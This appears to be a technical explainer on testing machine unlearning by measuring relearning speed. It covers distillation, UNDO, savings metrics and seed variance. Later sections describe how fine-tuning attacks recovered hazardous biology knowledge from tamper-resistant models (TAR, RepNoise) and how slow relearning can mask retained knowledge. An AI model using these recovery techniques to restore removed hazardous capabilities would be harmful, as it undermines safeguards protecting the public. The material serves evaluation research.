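Many unlearning methods aim to make a model's outputs indistinguishable from those of a model that was never taught the material. Lee and colleagues tested what would happen if a method achieved this, using two kinds of knowledge that are easy to leave out of training data.

In the language setting, the forget set was Korean text and the retain set was English text. The original model had 100 million weights and learned from a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each language. The never-taught model had the same design but learned only from the English. In the arithmetic setting, models with 300 million weights trained for 1,000 steps on English text mixed with equations and word problems. The original model's problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while the never-taught model had extra English text in place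 of the multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to imitate the never-taught one on text from both the retain and forget sets. At each point in a text, let *p*(*w*) be the probability that the never-taught model gives to the next token *w*, and *q*(*w*) the probability that the model in training gives to it. The training minimised

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

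which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It fell close to zero, so on Korean text the original model now made nearly the same predictions as a model that had never learned Korean. As a control, they trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the never-taught model in the same way.

Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the language setting and 2 million in the arithmetic setting. They repeated this with ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth. They tested the models every five steps and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would.

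At every learning rate, the matched original model relearned the forgotten material much faster than the never-taught model learned it. The network that had started from random weights learned at close to the never-taught model's speed. Lee and colleagues show these differences as learning curves but do not calculate savings from them.

Before relearning, the three models had almost identical outputs. Any measure based on outputs for this kind of text, such as accuracy, refusal rate or closeness to a never-taught model, must therefore give them almost identical scores. Yet one of them had kept something that made the forgotten material easy to relearn, which even the strictest output test would have missed.

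The match was only nearly perfect, so a small difference in the outputs might have remained. But Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that even exact agreement would not be enough. Let *h*(*x*) be a never-taught classifier's activations just before its last layer when the input is *x*, and suppose that the last layer multiplies them by a matrix *W*. Choose some *z* other than zero for which *Wz* = 0. Now imagine a second network that has the same activations for retained images but adds *z* to them for every forget-set image. Its outputs for those images are

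$$W(h(x)+z)=Wh(x)+Wz=Wh(x),$$

which are the same as before. For example, if the last layer just adds two activations together, (3, 1) and (4, 0) both give 4. The two networks agree on every image, but the second one's activations mark out the forget set.

The proof shows that such networks can exist, but not that training produces them. It also applies better to image classifiers than to language models. A suitable *z* always exists when the last layer has more inputs than outputs, but a language model's last layer usually has far more outputs, one for each possible token, than inputs. The hidden difference in Lee and colleagues' models is probably elsewhere in the network.

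### Copying outputs into another network

The result for the network that started from random weights also suggests a way to remove knowledge. That network was trained to imitate another's outputs, which is called distillation, and it learned the wanted behaviour without picking up whatever had made relearning fast. Developers normally have no never-taught model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead.

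They used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it processes forget-set text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh network of the same design. The fresh networks relearned substantially more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and some relearned almost as slowly as the never-taught model. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where the unlearning had worked less well. The RMU model got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt.

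Training a fresh network is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs", which damages the unlearned network instead of discarding it. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where *N* is a set of random starting weights, α controls how much of the old network to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is completely random. Distillation then repairs the network until it regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

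Lee and colleagues used the never-taught model to define a scale for the results:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{never-taught}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

Each *P* is a model's performance on the forgotten material after relearning. A score of 0 means UNDO made no difference, and a score of 1 means the forgotten material was as hard to relearn as it was for the never-taught model to learn.

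More damage gave more robustness but required more repair. In the language setting, α = 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the never-taught model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute needed to train that model. It reduced labelling much more, because it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

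UNDO did less well on a model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge that the WMDP questions test. It slowed relearning, but accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 percentage points, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods.

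The Gemma experiments had only 300 million tokens for repairing the model, or 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining, so the damage had to be small. When the damage was set to α = 0.6, the model's general-knowledge score fell from 55% to 25%, which is what guessing would give. The paper suggests that a developer with more computing power and the original data could do better. It compares the Gemma results only with other unlearning methods, so it is unclear how close UNDO came to complete removal.

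### Why one never-taught model is not enough

Because training is random, two models that were never taught the forgotten material will differ and may learn it at different speeds. Zhou ran into this problem with a plan to treat two models as behaving alike if a measure of the distance between their answer probabilities was below 0.03. Models with the same learning history but different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so even they would have failed this test.

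Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10 without one of its classes and used the spread among them as the reference. They measured how similarly two networks represent a set of images, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. For images of the forgotten class, pairs of these models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. An extra model trained without the class, kept aside to check the method, had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten.

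All seven unlearning methods fell outside the range for these images. SCRUB's similarity to the never-taught models was only 0.52, lower than the original model's 0.58, even though its accuracy of 0% on the forgotten class and 99% on the others looks like ideal unlearning. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) found a related pattern on a much larger image collection, where every unlearned model remained more similar to the original model than to a retrained one.

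Yong and colleagues then trained some of the models on five images of the forgotten class. They counted how many epochs, or passes through the training images, it took for a model to recognise 90% of new images from that class.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
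| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

Yong and colleagues trained ten never-taught models, three of which did not recover at all. If they had trained only one, and it had been among these three, any recovery by an unlearned model would have looked like evidence of hidden knowledge. With ten, they could show that the slowest SSD run was nine epochs faster than the fastest never-taught model. Savings, calculated from the midpoints of the successful runs, were roughly a third for SSD and two thirds for POUR-D.

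SCRUB's result is much less informative, even though it recovered quickly. A model that labels every image as the forgotten class would also score perfectly on that class and 0% on the others. Amnesiac's failure to recover does not show that it removed the class, because some models that were never taught the class failed too.

Each unlearning method had only three runs, and the models were small image classifiers. The original and never-taught CIFAR-10 models also started from weights trained on a related set of photographs, so even the never-taught ones had some useful visual features. Repeating this with ten large language models would cost far more, and few testers could afford to train even one.

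### Whether an empty gap would refill quickly

If someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model and left the rest untouched, the remaining knowledge would still fit the missing material closely. Training on a few pages might then be enough to restore all the missing material, in which case fast relearning would count against even a perfect removal.

Roger is not sure that this makes relearning tests too strict. If a little training can use the gap to recover the missing knowledge, the removal gives little assurance that someone misusing the model could not recover it too. Roger adds that much depends on how the developer made the gap. If every fact about the novels had been replaced with its opposite, anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the facts by reversing the model's answers.

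Comparing the unlearned model with models that were never taught the material answers part of the objection. Those models also know about boarding schools and children's fiction, so if such general knowledge is enough to make relearning fast, they should learn the material quickly too. If the unlearned model learns no faster than they do, the test gives no evidence that it kept anything. Roger's concern about misuse would remain, since an attacker could quickly teach the topic to either model, but better unlearning would not solve that problem.

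If the unlearned model relearns the forget set faster than a model that was never taught it, the original training must have left some trace, though the trace need not contain the forgotten facts. The original model learned its other knowledge alongside the forget set, and that knowledge may have adapted to it. Plantinga and colleagues found something similar in their speech networks. The advantage in relearning German shrank the most when they replaced the earliest layers with those of networks that had never been trained on German. Those layers process basic features of sound, so the networks had probably kept a way of processing German speech more than knowledge of German words.

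Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which uses the example of two possible founding years for the WHO, suggests a way to distinguish such a trace from the facts themselves. A tester could train one copy of the unlearned model on the true story and another on an equally plausible altered version, much as Nelson compared unchanged and changed pairs. If the model learned both equally fast, the trace would seem to apply to any story of that kind. If it learned the true story faster, some information about the original would probably have survived.

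## Measuring the savings

Once testers have chosen a comparison model, they can train it and the unlearned model on the forget set and count the steps each needs to reach the same accuracy. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 80% accuracy after 30 steps and a never-taught model reaches it after 120. The ratio of their step counts is 30/120, or 0.25. If the never-taught model's count replaces the first session in Ebbinghaus's formula, savings are (120 − 30)/120, or 75%. Both counts depend on how the tester sets up the training, and a poor set-up can hide real savings or produce apparent savings where none exist.

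### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

An early measure, relearn time, is simply the unlearned model's own count. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used several methods to make small image classifiers forget one class, or a hundred images from it. They then trained each network on the full dataset again for 50 epochs, with the forgotten images included, and recorded

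$$T=\min\{e:\ell_e<\tau\}.$$

Relearn time *T* is the first epoch *e* at which ℓ<sub>e</sub>, the loss after *e* epochs, drops below a fixed threshold τ. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the correct labels.

Measuring how quickly networks relearned revealed differences that didn't show up in their error rates. After unlearning with a form of gradient difference, one network misclassified every image of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 20.2% of the whole test set. A network never trained on that class had almost the same error rates, 100% and 21.1%. But the unlearned network relearned the class very quickly, so Golatkar and colleagues concluded that the method had removed very little information.

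They described the ideal relearn time only as slow, although they also plotted a never-taught network's time for comparison. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) made that comparison part of the definition, so that an ideal method gives a relearn time comparable to a retrained model's. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, turned the two counts into a ratio, the anamnesis index:

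$$\text{AIN}=\frac{rt(M_{\text{unlearned}})}{rt(M_{\text{never-taught}})}.$$

*rt*(*M*) is the number of training steps model *M* needs to come within α% of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Chundawat and colleagues suggest an α of 5 to 10. A much larger α pushes the ratio towards 1 regardless of what the model has kept, and a much smaller α makes the ratio unstable.

An index of 1 means the unlearned model relearns as fast as the never-taught model. An index well below 1 suggests it kept some of the knowledge. Chundawat and colleagues interpret an index far above 1 as a sign that unlearning changed the weights so much that someone could detect it. The invented model that needed 30 steps instead of 120 has an index of 0.25, so its savings, defined as 1 − AIN, are 0.75.

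On one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, Chundawat and colleagues' main method scored 0.81 and their simpler one 0.11, which correspond to savings of 19% and 89%. On two other types of network, the main method scored 211 and 212. Taken literally, an index of 211 means savings of −21,000%. They explain that the never-taught models reached the target in a single epoch, which made the ratios enormous. When the comparison model learns the material almost at once, the index mostly reflects how finely the tester measured training time.

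Ratios are also awkward to average. If an unlearned model takes twice as long as its comparison model in one run and half as long in another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.25, which makes the unlearned model look slower overall. Averaging the logarithms gives zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. Reporting the step counts along with any ratio is safest.

### Setting up the test

The tester should fix the criterion before the test, because choosing it afterwards can produce almost any result. Chundawat and colleagues noticed that unlearned models sometimes regained much of their accuracy in very few steps but took a long time to return to the original level. Suppose such a model reaches 60% accuracy after 20 steps and 80% after 200, while a never-taught model reaches 60% after 80 steps and 80% after 120. Savings are 75% if the criterion is 60% accuracy, and −67% if it is 80%.

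One safeguard is to choose the criterion using facts that are excluded from the final result. Zhou set aside 384 of 576 invented facts for such decisions. At least 70% of these facts reached a probability of 90%, whether or not the model had learned them before. No higher level met that standard, so Zhou used 90% as the criterion for the remaining 192 facts.

Both models need the same relearning examples, and the test questions should use different wording from the training sentences. Otherwise a model could meet the criterion by learning a sentence rather than a fact. Zhou trained on sentences such as "Relearn: the element of Myrorak is zoridium" and tested with prompts such as "Final check. Myrorak's element?" The tester also has to decide whether to mix in other material, as Golatkar and colleagues did by using the full dataset. Training on the forget set alone is quicker, but it may damage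 the model's other abilities. This happened in Yong and colleagues' experiment, where the SCRUB classifiers recovered the forgotten class but lost all the others. Testing the model on the retain set during relearning will reveal such damage.

The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, can also bias the comparison. Zhou used AdamW, which keeps running averages of recent gradients, so an optimiser reused from unlearning would carry some of that history into relearning. Zhou therefore started a new optimiser for every fact and every version of the model, and kept the learning rate constant. Chundawat and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value whenever accuracy failed to improve for two epochs. Although every model followed the same rule, two models could end up with different learning rates, and a difference in their step counts would then partly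 reflect the schedule.

The learning rate should be low enough that the never-taught model needs many steps. If it takes two steps and the unlearned model takes one, savings are 50%, but one more step for the unlearned model would reduce savings to zero. If the rate is too low, both models may fail to learn the material within the budget, the largest number of steps the tester allows. Lee and colleagues repeated their test at ten learning rates, so their conclusion did not depend on a single rate.

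The tester then trains both models and records their whole learning curves, not only the moment they meet the criterion, so that other researchers can apply a different criterion without repeating the experiment. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) argues that relearning time in seconds gives little insight into how learning proceeds, and proposes a measure based on convergence instead. Seconds also depend on the hardware, so steps or examples are the better unit. Plantinga and colleagues tested their speech networks every 100 steps and drew a straight line between the two nearest results to estimate when each network reached 70% accuracy.

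### Items that never reach the criterion

Some facts will not reach the criterion within the budget. Suppose seven of ten facts take 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8 steps, and the other three have not reached it after 64. Leaving those three out gives an average of 4.3 steps, which makes the model look faster than it was. Counting each as 64 gives an average of 22.2, but that average would be higher if the budget were 128 steps.

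The median avoids this problem as long as more than half of the facts are relearned within 64 steps. It lies between the fifth and sixth values, at 5 steps, and stays there however long the last three take. Zhou used the Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard for studies that end before every case has reached the outcome, such as medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. It treats a fact that has not been relearned as taking more than 64 steps, without guessing how many more. If over half of the facts fail, the tester knows only that the median exceeds 64 steps. The number of failures should appear beside the median, since unlearning may greatly slow the relearning of a few facts and leave the others unchanged.

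### Repeating the test over seeds

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Many researchers train one original model and then run their unlearning method on it several times with different seeds. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why this is not enough. If a tester trains *I* original models and unlearns each of them *J* times, the variance of the average score is

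$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

The first variance in the brackets comes from differences between original models, and the second from differences between unlearning runs on the same model. More unlearning runs reduce only the second.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated the variance between original models and between unlearning runs by training 75 image classifiers per setting and running unlearning ten times on each. For a method called UNSIR, these variances in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9, respectively. At those values, the mean of ten runs from one original model would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, while the mean of one run from each of ten original models would have one of about 2.5. Their corrected version of SSD always gives the same result from the same original model, so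 repeating it on one model can't show how much results vary between models. That variance averaged 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points.

These are variances in accuracy rather than savings, but the formula holds for any score, including a relearning time. Training is expensive, so it can still make sense to unlearn each model more than once. The best number of runs per model is about

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}},$$

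where *c* stands for cost. If the two variances are equal and training costs nine times as much as unlearning and testing, the tester should do three runs per model. In a relearning test, the cost of each run includes the relearning itself.

Nobody will pretrain a large language model ten times for this purpose, but if the facts are invented, the tester only has to repeat the fine-tuning that taught them. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on a collection of invented facts in about ten minutes. Long unlearning runs may need more repetitions than short ones. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, over four seeds of a 1.5-billion-weight model, uncertainty about the probability of the forgotten text grew steadily during unlearning.

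### Zhou's experiment

Zhou's *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* follows most of this procedure for individual facts. Its 576 facts cover six relations, such as "element", with eight possible answers per relation and twelve invented names per answer. Zhou rejected the 12.6% of candidates for which the language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked the intended answer first, because otherwise some of the comparison facts would have been easy to guess.

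Each fact had three possible learning histories, which Zhou calls Learned, Control and Wrong. In the Learned history, the model saw sentences stating that Myrorak's element is zoridium and others giving Myrorak's registry code. In the Control history, it saw Myrorak's registry code and a sentence stating that zoridium is the element of a different name, Dalooq. In the Wrong history, it learned that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

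Zhou rotated the facts through the histories in separate training runs, so that each fact was Learned in one run and Control in another and an unusually easy fact could not favour either side. Training continued until all the versions passed a set of checks at the same point, because a version that had trained for longer might have relearned faster for that reason alone. The checks included answering at least 90% of the questions about the Learned facts correctly, and at least 90% of the registry-code questions for the Control names.

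Zhou then trained every version on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. The Learned facts faded quickly and then partly recovered, even though the stream never repeated them. In tests at widely spaced points, forgetting seemed to be deepest after 250 steps. Tests at closer intervals put the low point between steps 75 and 125, where the remaining advantage of Learned over Control was only about a third as large as at step 250. Zhou chose step 100 for the main test. Each relearning run started from that step and trained the model on a single fact for up to 64 updates, using two sentences that stated it.

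To measure progress, Zhou took the probabilities of the eight possible answers, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the log-odds of the correct one:

$$L=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*L* is about −1.9 at chance, where *p* is 1/8, and about 2.2 at the 90% criterion. It is measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Because *p* is calculated over only the eight valid answers, changes in how readily the model answers in the right format do not affect *L*.

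For each fact *i*, the gain after *u* updates is *g<sub>i</sub>*(*u*) = *L<sub>i</sub>*(*u*) − *L<sub>i</sub>*(0). Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, written *ḡ<sub>i</sub>*, and compared the two histories across *N* = 192 facts:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar g_i^{\,\text{Learned}}-\bar g_i^{\,\text{Control}}\right).$$

The formula is a difference in differences. Suppose a fact starts at −0.5 in the Learned version and averages 1.5 over the early updates, while in Control it starts at −0.9 and averages 0.9. The gains are 2.0 and 1.8, so this fact contributes 0.2. The formula subtracts each version's starting point before comparing them, so the Learned version's higher start does not count as savings.

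Across three seeds, *S* averaged 0.177 nats. The table gives the result for each seed, with Zhou's conversion into updates.

| Seed | Savings in nats (95% range) | Savings at matched starting levels | Updates saved | Share of the updates needed for a new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 (0.075 to 0.249) | 0.222 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.209 (0.061 to 0.350) | 0.264 | 0.78 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.162 (0.048 to 0.266) | 0.248 | 0.51 | 14% |

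The last two columns average 0.69 updates, as reported earlier, or about 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 updates that a new fact typically needed. This percentage is weaker evidence than the result in nats because a model can't be trained for a fraction of an update. Zhou tested the model after two updates and after four but not after three, so the crossing points are estimates from a curve drawn between the two. The facts were so easy to teach that the whole effect fits within one update. A lower learning rate would have spread it over several.

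### Adjusting for what the model still remembers

At the start of relearning, the Learned version still led Control by about 0.4 nats, a larger gap than the savings themselves. The formula removes this lead from the gain, but starting ahead might still speed up relearning. If so, the savings would be a side effect of incomplete forgetting.

Zhou checked this in two ways. The first was a regression, which fits a straight line relating each fact's savings to its lead before relearning. The line's value at a lead of zero estimates the savings for a fact with no measurable lead. This estimate was positive for all three seeds and larger than the unadjusted savings for two of them. The second check fitted a smooth curve of gain against starting level for each version and compared the curves at equal starting levels. The results are in the third column of the table, and all three are higher than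 the raw values.

So the remaining lead probably does not explain the savings, and may have hidden some of them. But both methods need enough facts with similar starting levels in the two versions. If few Learned facts had really lost their lead, the estimate at zero lead would be partly an extrapolation.

Plantinga and colleagues' networks came closer to complete forgetting. After 4,000 updates on French, their accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% scored by a network that received scrambled sound instead of the real recording. They still showed the 12.8% savings described earlier, with a 95% range of 10.9% to 14.8% across seeds. Savings can therefore remain when a network's output shows almost no sign of the earlier learning, at least for a skill like recognising speech.

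Neither experiment involved deliberate unlearning. In Zhou's, the model forgot old facts only as a side effect of learning new ones. Methods like NPO and RMU target the forget set directly, so they might remove more of it, or they might suppress the output and leave more behind. Kitago and colleagues found that people who had returned to the same behaviour by different routes showed different savings, and the same may well be true of networks. The 18% figure comes from one small model, one kind of fact and one way of forgetting, so it generalizes less readily than the method used to measure it.

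### Total steps and early gain

Zhou's two measures, updates saved and early gain, can give very different results. At the beginning of the stream, before the model had forgotten anything, early gain (*S*) was −4.89 nats, because a model that already gives the right answer has almost nothing to gain, while Control still has everything to learn. Ebbinghaus's formula would give savings close to 100% for the same facts, since they need no relearning. Early gain is therefore useful only after most of the visible knowledge has gone. It was still −2.72 after 25 steps, then stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 from step 50 to step 250.

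Counting updates has the opposite weakness, because the count includes the lead. A new fact starts near chance and gains about four nats in about four updates, so a lead of 0.4 nats is worth about 0.4 updates, more than half of the 0.69 updates saved that Zhou found. This estimate is rough because the pace of learning varies, but it suggests that much of the 18% saving came from what the model could still express, and less from faster learning.

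After deliberate unlearning, a model may start lower than one that was never taught. Kaleem's unlearned models, for example, gave the forgotten city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. Suppose an unlearned model starts at −8 nats and a never-taught one at −2, and both reach 2 after ten updates. Counting updates shows no savings, but the unlearned model gained 10 nats and the never-taught one only 4, which looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. The larger gain might only mean that the suppression was easy to reverse. A tester should publish both curves with their starting points, because neither the update count nor the gain can settle this alone.

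Measured savings also depend on when the tester stops. In Zhou's experiment, the gap between Learned and Control was widest after about two updates and had almost vanished by the sixteenth, as both versions approached the correct answer. A tester who compared them only at the end would have found almost no difference. A high accuracy target can also lower the percentage saved. If an unlearned model reaches 50% accuracy in 10 steps instead of 20, and both models then need another 100 steps to reach 95%, savings drop from 50% to about 8%, although the unlearned model is 10 steps ahead in both cases.

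### How large a difference counts

Zhou had planned to measure savings only once the Learned and Control versions behaved alike, with answer probabilities within 0.03 of each other. The closest they came without ruining the model was about 0.042. Zhou first took this for a failure of the training, but models that differ only in their seeds are 0.040 apart, which is already more than the planned margin.

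The remedy is to measure that ordinary variation before setting a threshold, by training several never-taught models with different seeds and calculating the savings of one relative to another. The savings should average zero, and their spread shows how much can arise by chance. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the never-taught classifiers that recovered took between 44 and 48 epochs, so one could appear to save up to 8% compared with another. An unlearned model that saved 5% would have been within the normal range, but even the slowest SSD run saved 20% compared with the fastest never-taught model.

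The number of models limits how confident the tester can be. If an unlearned model is no different from seven never-taught ones, it still has a one in eight chance of learning fastest. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs 19 never-taught models. Testing several unlearned models takes fewer models overall, since the chance that three of them would all beat all seven is one in 120. That calculation assumes the three come from separately trained originals, because three runs on the same original would share whatever was unusual about it.

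Requiring an exact match with a retrained model would be much too strict. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a statistical test that flagged every approximate unlearning method when it allowed no difference from the retrained model. Even with some tolerance, it flagged models retrained from scratch without the forget set, because their retraining used a different batch size or half as many steps. The paper proposes comparing the unlearned model's distance from the retrained model with its distance from the original. The original model could be a similar reference point in a relearning test, since it shows how quickly a network meets the criterion when it has lost nothing.

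Zhou adds that variation between seeds sets only a minimum for the threshold. With enough repetitions, a tester could reliably detect savings of 1%, but whether savings that small matter depends on what the knowledge is and who might want it back, which calibration can't determine. The wording of the questions must also stay fixed. When Zhou put the same question to the same model in different words, its answer probabilities differed by 0.191 on average, nearly five times the difference between seeds.

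### Averages and single facts

The savings of 0.177 nats are an average over 192 facts, and savings on individual facts varied widely. For seed 0, the 95% range of 0.075 to 0.249 implies a standard deviation between facts of about 0.6 nats, nearly four times the average savings of 0.160. If the results followed a bell curve, about two in five facts would have had negative savings, meaning that the model gained less on those facts after learning them than after seeing only their parts. The average is good evidence that the model kept something about the facts as a group, but very weak evidence that it kept any particular fact, such as the one about Myrorak.

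An average can also hide a serious failure. If unlearning completely removes 95 facts out of 100 and leaves the other five untouched, average savings are 5%, which may be within the normal range for never-taught models. That might be acceptable for a broad topic, but if the facts are a hundred people's home addresses, five of those people have had no protection. The tester should therefore look at the distribution of savings across facts and check whether more of them show high savings than in a comparison between two never-taught models.

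Such a comparison can show that some facts probably survived, but not which ones, because the network will relearn a few facts quickly by chance. To find out whether Orla Venn's birthplace survived, the tester would have to repeat the experiment on that fact with many seeds. If most of the spread in Zhou's results is random variation between runs, the tester would need about 60 repetitions to measure savings of 0.16 nats with a standard error of 0.08 nats.

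## Slow relearning that is not removal

An unlearned model that relearns the forget set as slowly as a never-taught model may have lost the knowledge. But anything that makes a network harder to train will slow its relearning, whether or not the knowledge is still there. Developers can slow relearning on purpose, unlearning can slow it by damaging the network, and testers can slow it by choosing poor training settings.

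### What a step count measures

A standard result about gradient descent shows why the number of steps is ambiguous. Let *D* be the distance between a model's current weights and weights that fit the relearning examples. Let *L* be the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope can change as the weights move. High curvature forces training to take small steps, because a large one would overshoot. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use the result that, with a well-chosen step size, the slope falls below a small value ε within

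$$k=\left(\frac{LD}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

steps. Testers want to know about *D*, because a model that still holds most of the knowledge should need only small changes to its weights. What they observe is closer to *k*, which also depends on *L*. If an unlearned model has a third as far to go as a never-taught one but three times the curvature, the formula gives both the same number of steps. The formula is only a worst-case limit, so real training may be faster.

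Rosati and colleagues show that a developer can raise the curvature without changing the model's outputs. The altered model keeps all its knowledge but takes much longer to fine-tune, so slow learning alone can't show that knowledge is missing. They also prove that someone who knows enough about the alteration can restore fast training, but that this makes the model larger.

### Training that resists fine-tuning

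When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, so researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model so that harmful text produces activations close to random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), first unlearns a topic, then repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that they fail. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, but the paper reported that the model also resisted far longer runs of real fine-tuning.

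Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both methods on the models their developers had released. The TAR paper had reported that two fine-tuning set-ups left accuracy on the WMDP biology questions near chance and a third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each set-up five times, changing only the random seed. The best run of each set-up passed 60%, close to the accuracy before unlearning. The published figures were within the range of the new runs, so the original tests were probably accurate but too few.

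RepNoise had a similar problem. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating the test always gave the same result. Once Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most effective of five runs made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates. TAR's developers found in their own repeats that it held consistently for 500 steps but varied by 1,000, and *Representation Noising* acknowledges that its method is very sensitive to the settings, including the seed.

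The results also varied with the training software and with small changes to the settings. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a TAR model could start with very large gradients and a sudden jump in the loss, and they suspect that these first steps broke the model's performance. A tester who sees such a jump should consider whether the training went wrong before concluding that the model had nothing to recover.

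Their strongest evidence against removal came from training the models on data that did not contain the forgotten material. This largely restored the TAR model's accuracy on the biology questions and the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Since the data had not taught those abilities, the models must have kept most of what they needed for them.

Testing at only one learning rate can mislead even when the training has no fault. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned versions of an eight-billion-weight model at five rates. At the lowest rate, the TAR version's accuracy on the biology questions rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it reached 63.8% in about 66 steps. A tester who used only the lowest rate might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR still had some effect, since a version unlearned with RMU reached a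 similar accuracy in only 30 steps at the higher rate.

### Relearning delay as a training goal

Khoa Tran and Simon Woo make slow relearning the explicit aim of unlearning in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. Their measure adds up the model's errors over the whole of relearning:

$$\text{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(E_t-E^*\right).$$

*E<sub>t</sub>* is the error on the forget set after *t* rounds of relearning, and *E*\* is the error of a fully trained model. In the image-classification tests, the error was the share of forget-set images the model got wrong, and the score was the sum of these errors over 100 epochs. A model that gets every image wrong for 20 epochs and every image right afterwards scores 20.

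The measure uses the whole learning curve, so testers don't have to choose an accuracy criterion. But it combines the model's starting point with its speed of learning, so a model that starts at 80% accuracy and never improves scores about 20. Still, in one comparison the measure correctly ranked a never-taught model highest, at 44.9. SCRUB scored 8.4, and a model that had only continued training on the retain set scored 4.3.

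To find a way of increasing the delay, Tran and Woo analyse a simplified case in which the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl. Let κ be the bowl's steepest curvature divided by its shallowest, a ratio called the condition number. With suitable gradient descent, each step removes at least 1/κ of the remaining excess loss, so the excess after *t* steps is at most *e*<sup>−*t*/κ</sup> times its starting value. Adding this up over all steps gives

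$$\text{RCD}\le\kappa\,(\ell_0-\ell^*),$$

where ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the loss on the forget set when relearning begins and ℓ\* is the lowest possible loss. If κ is 100, each step removes at least 1% of the excess, and the total delay is at most 100 times the starting excess.

This suggests two ways to lengthen relearning, which are to raise the starting loss and to raise the condition number. The method tries to do both while preserving the retain set. Each update is

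$$\theta_t=\alpha\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)N_t-\eta\nabla_{\text{retain}}+c\,\eta\nabla_{\text{forget}}.$$

The last two terms are ordinary training on the retain set and weaker gradient ascent on the forget set. The first two shrink the old weights slightly and add random starting weights *N<sub>t</sub>*, because untrained networks tend to have high condition numbers. UNDO also mixes old weights with random ones, but only once. This method draws new noise at every step, so most of it cancels out. With α = 0.9999, one of the values used in the paper, the accumulated noise never exceeds 1% of the size of normal starting weights, so in practice these two terms mostly shrink the old weights.

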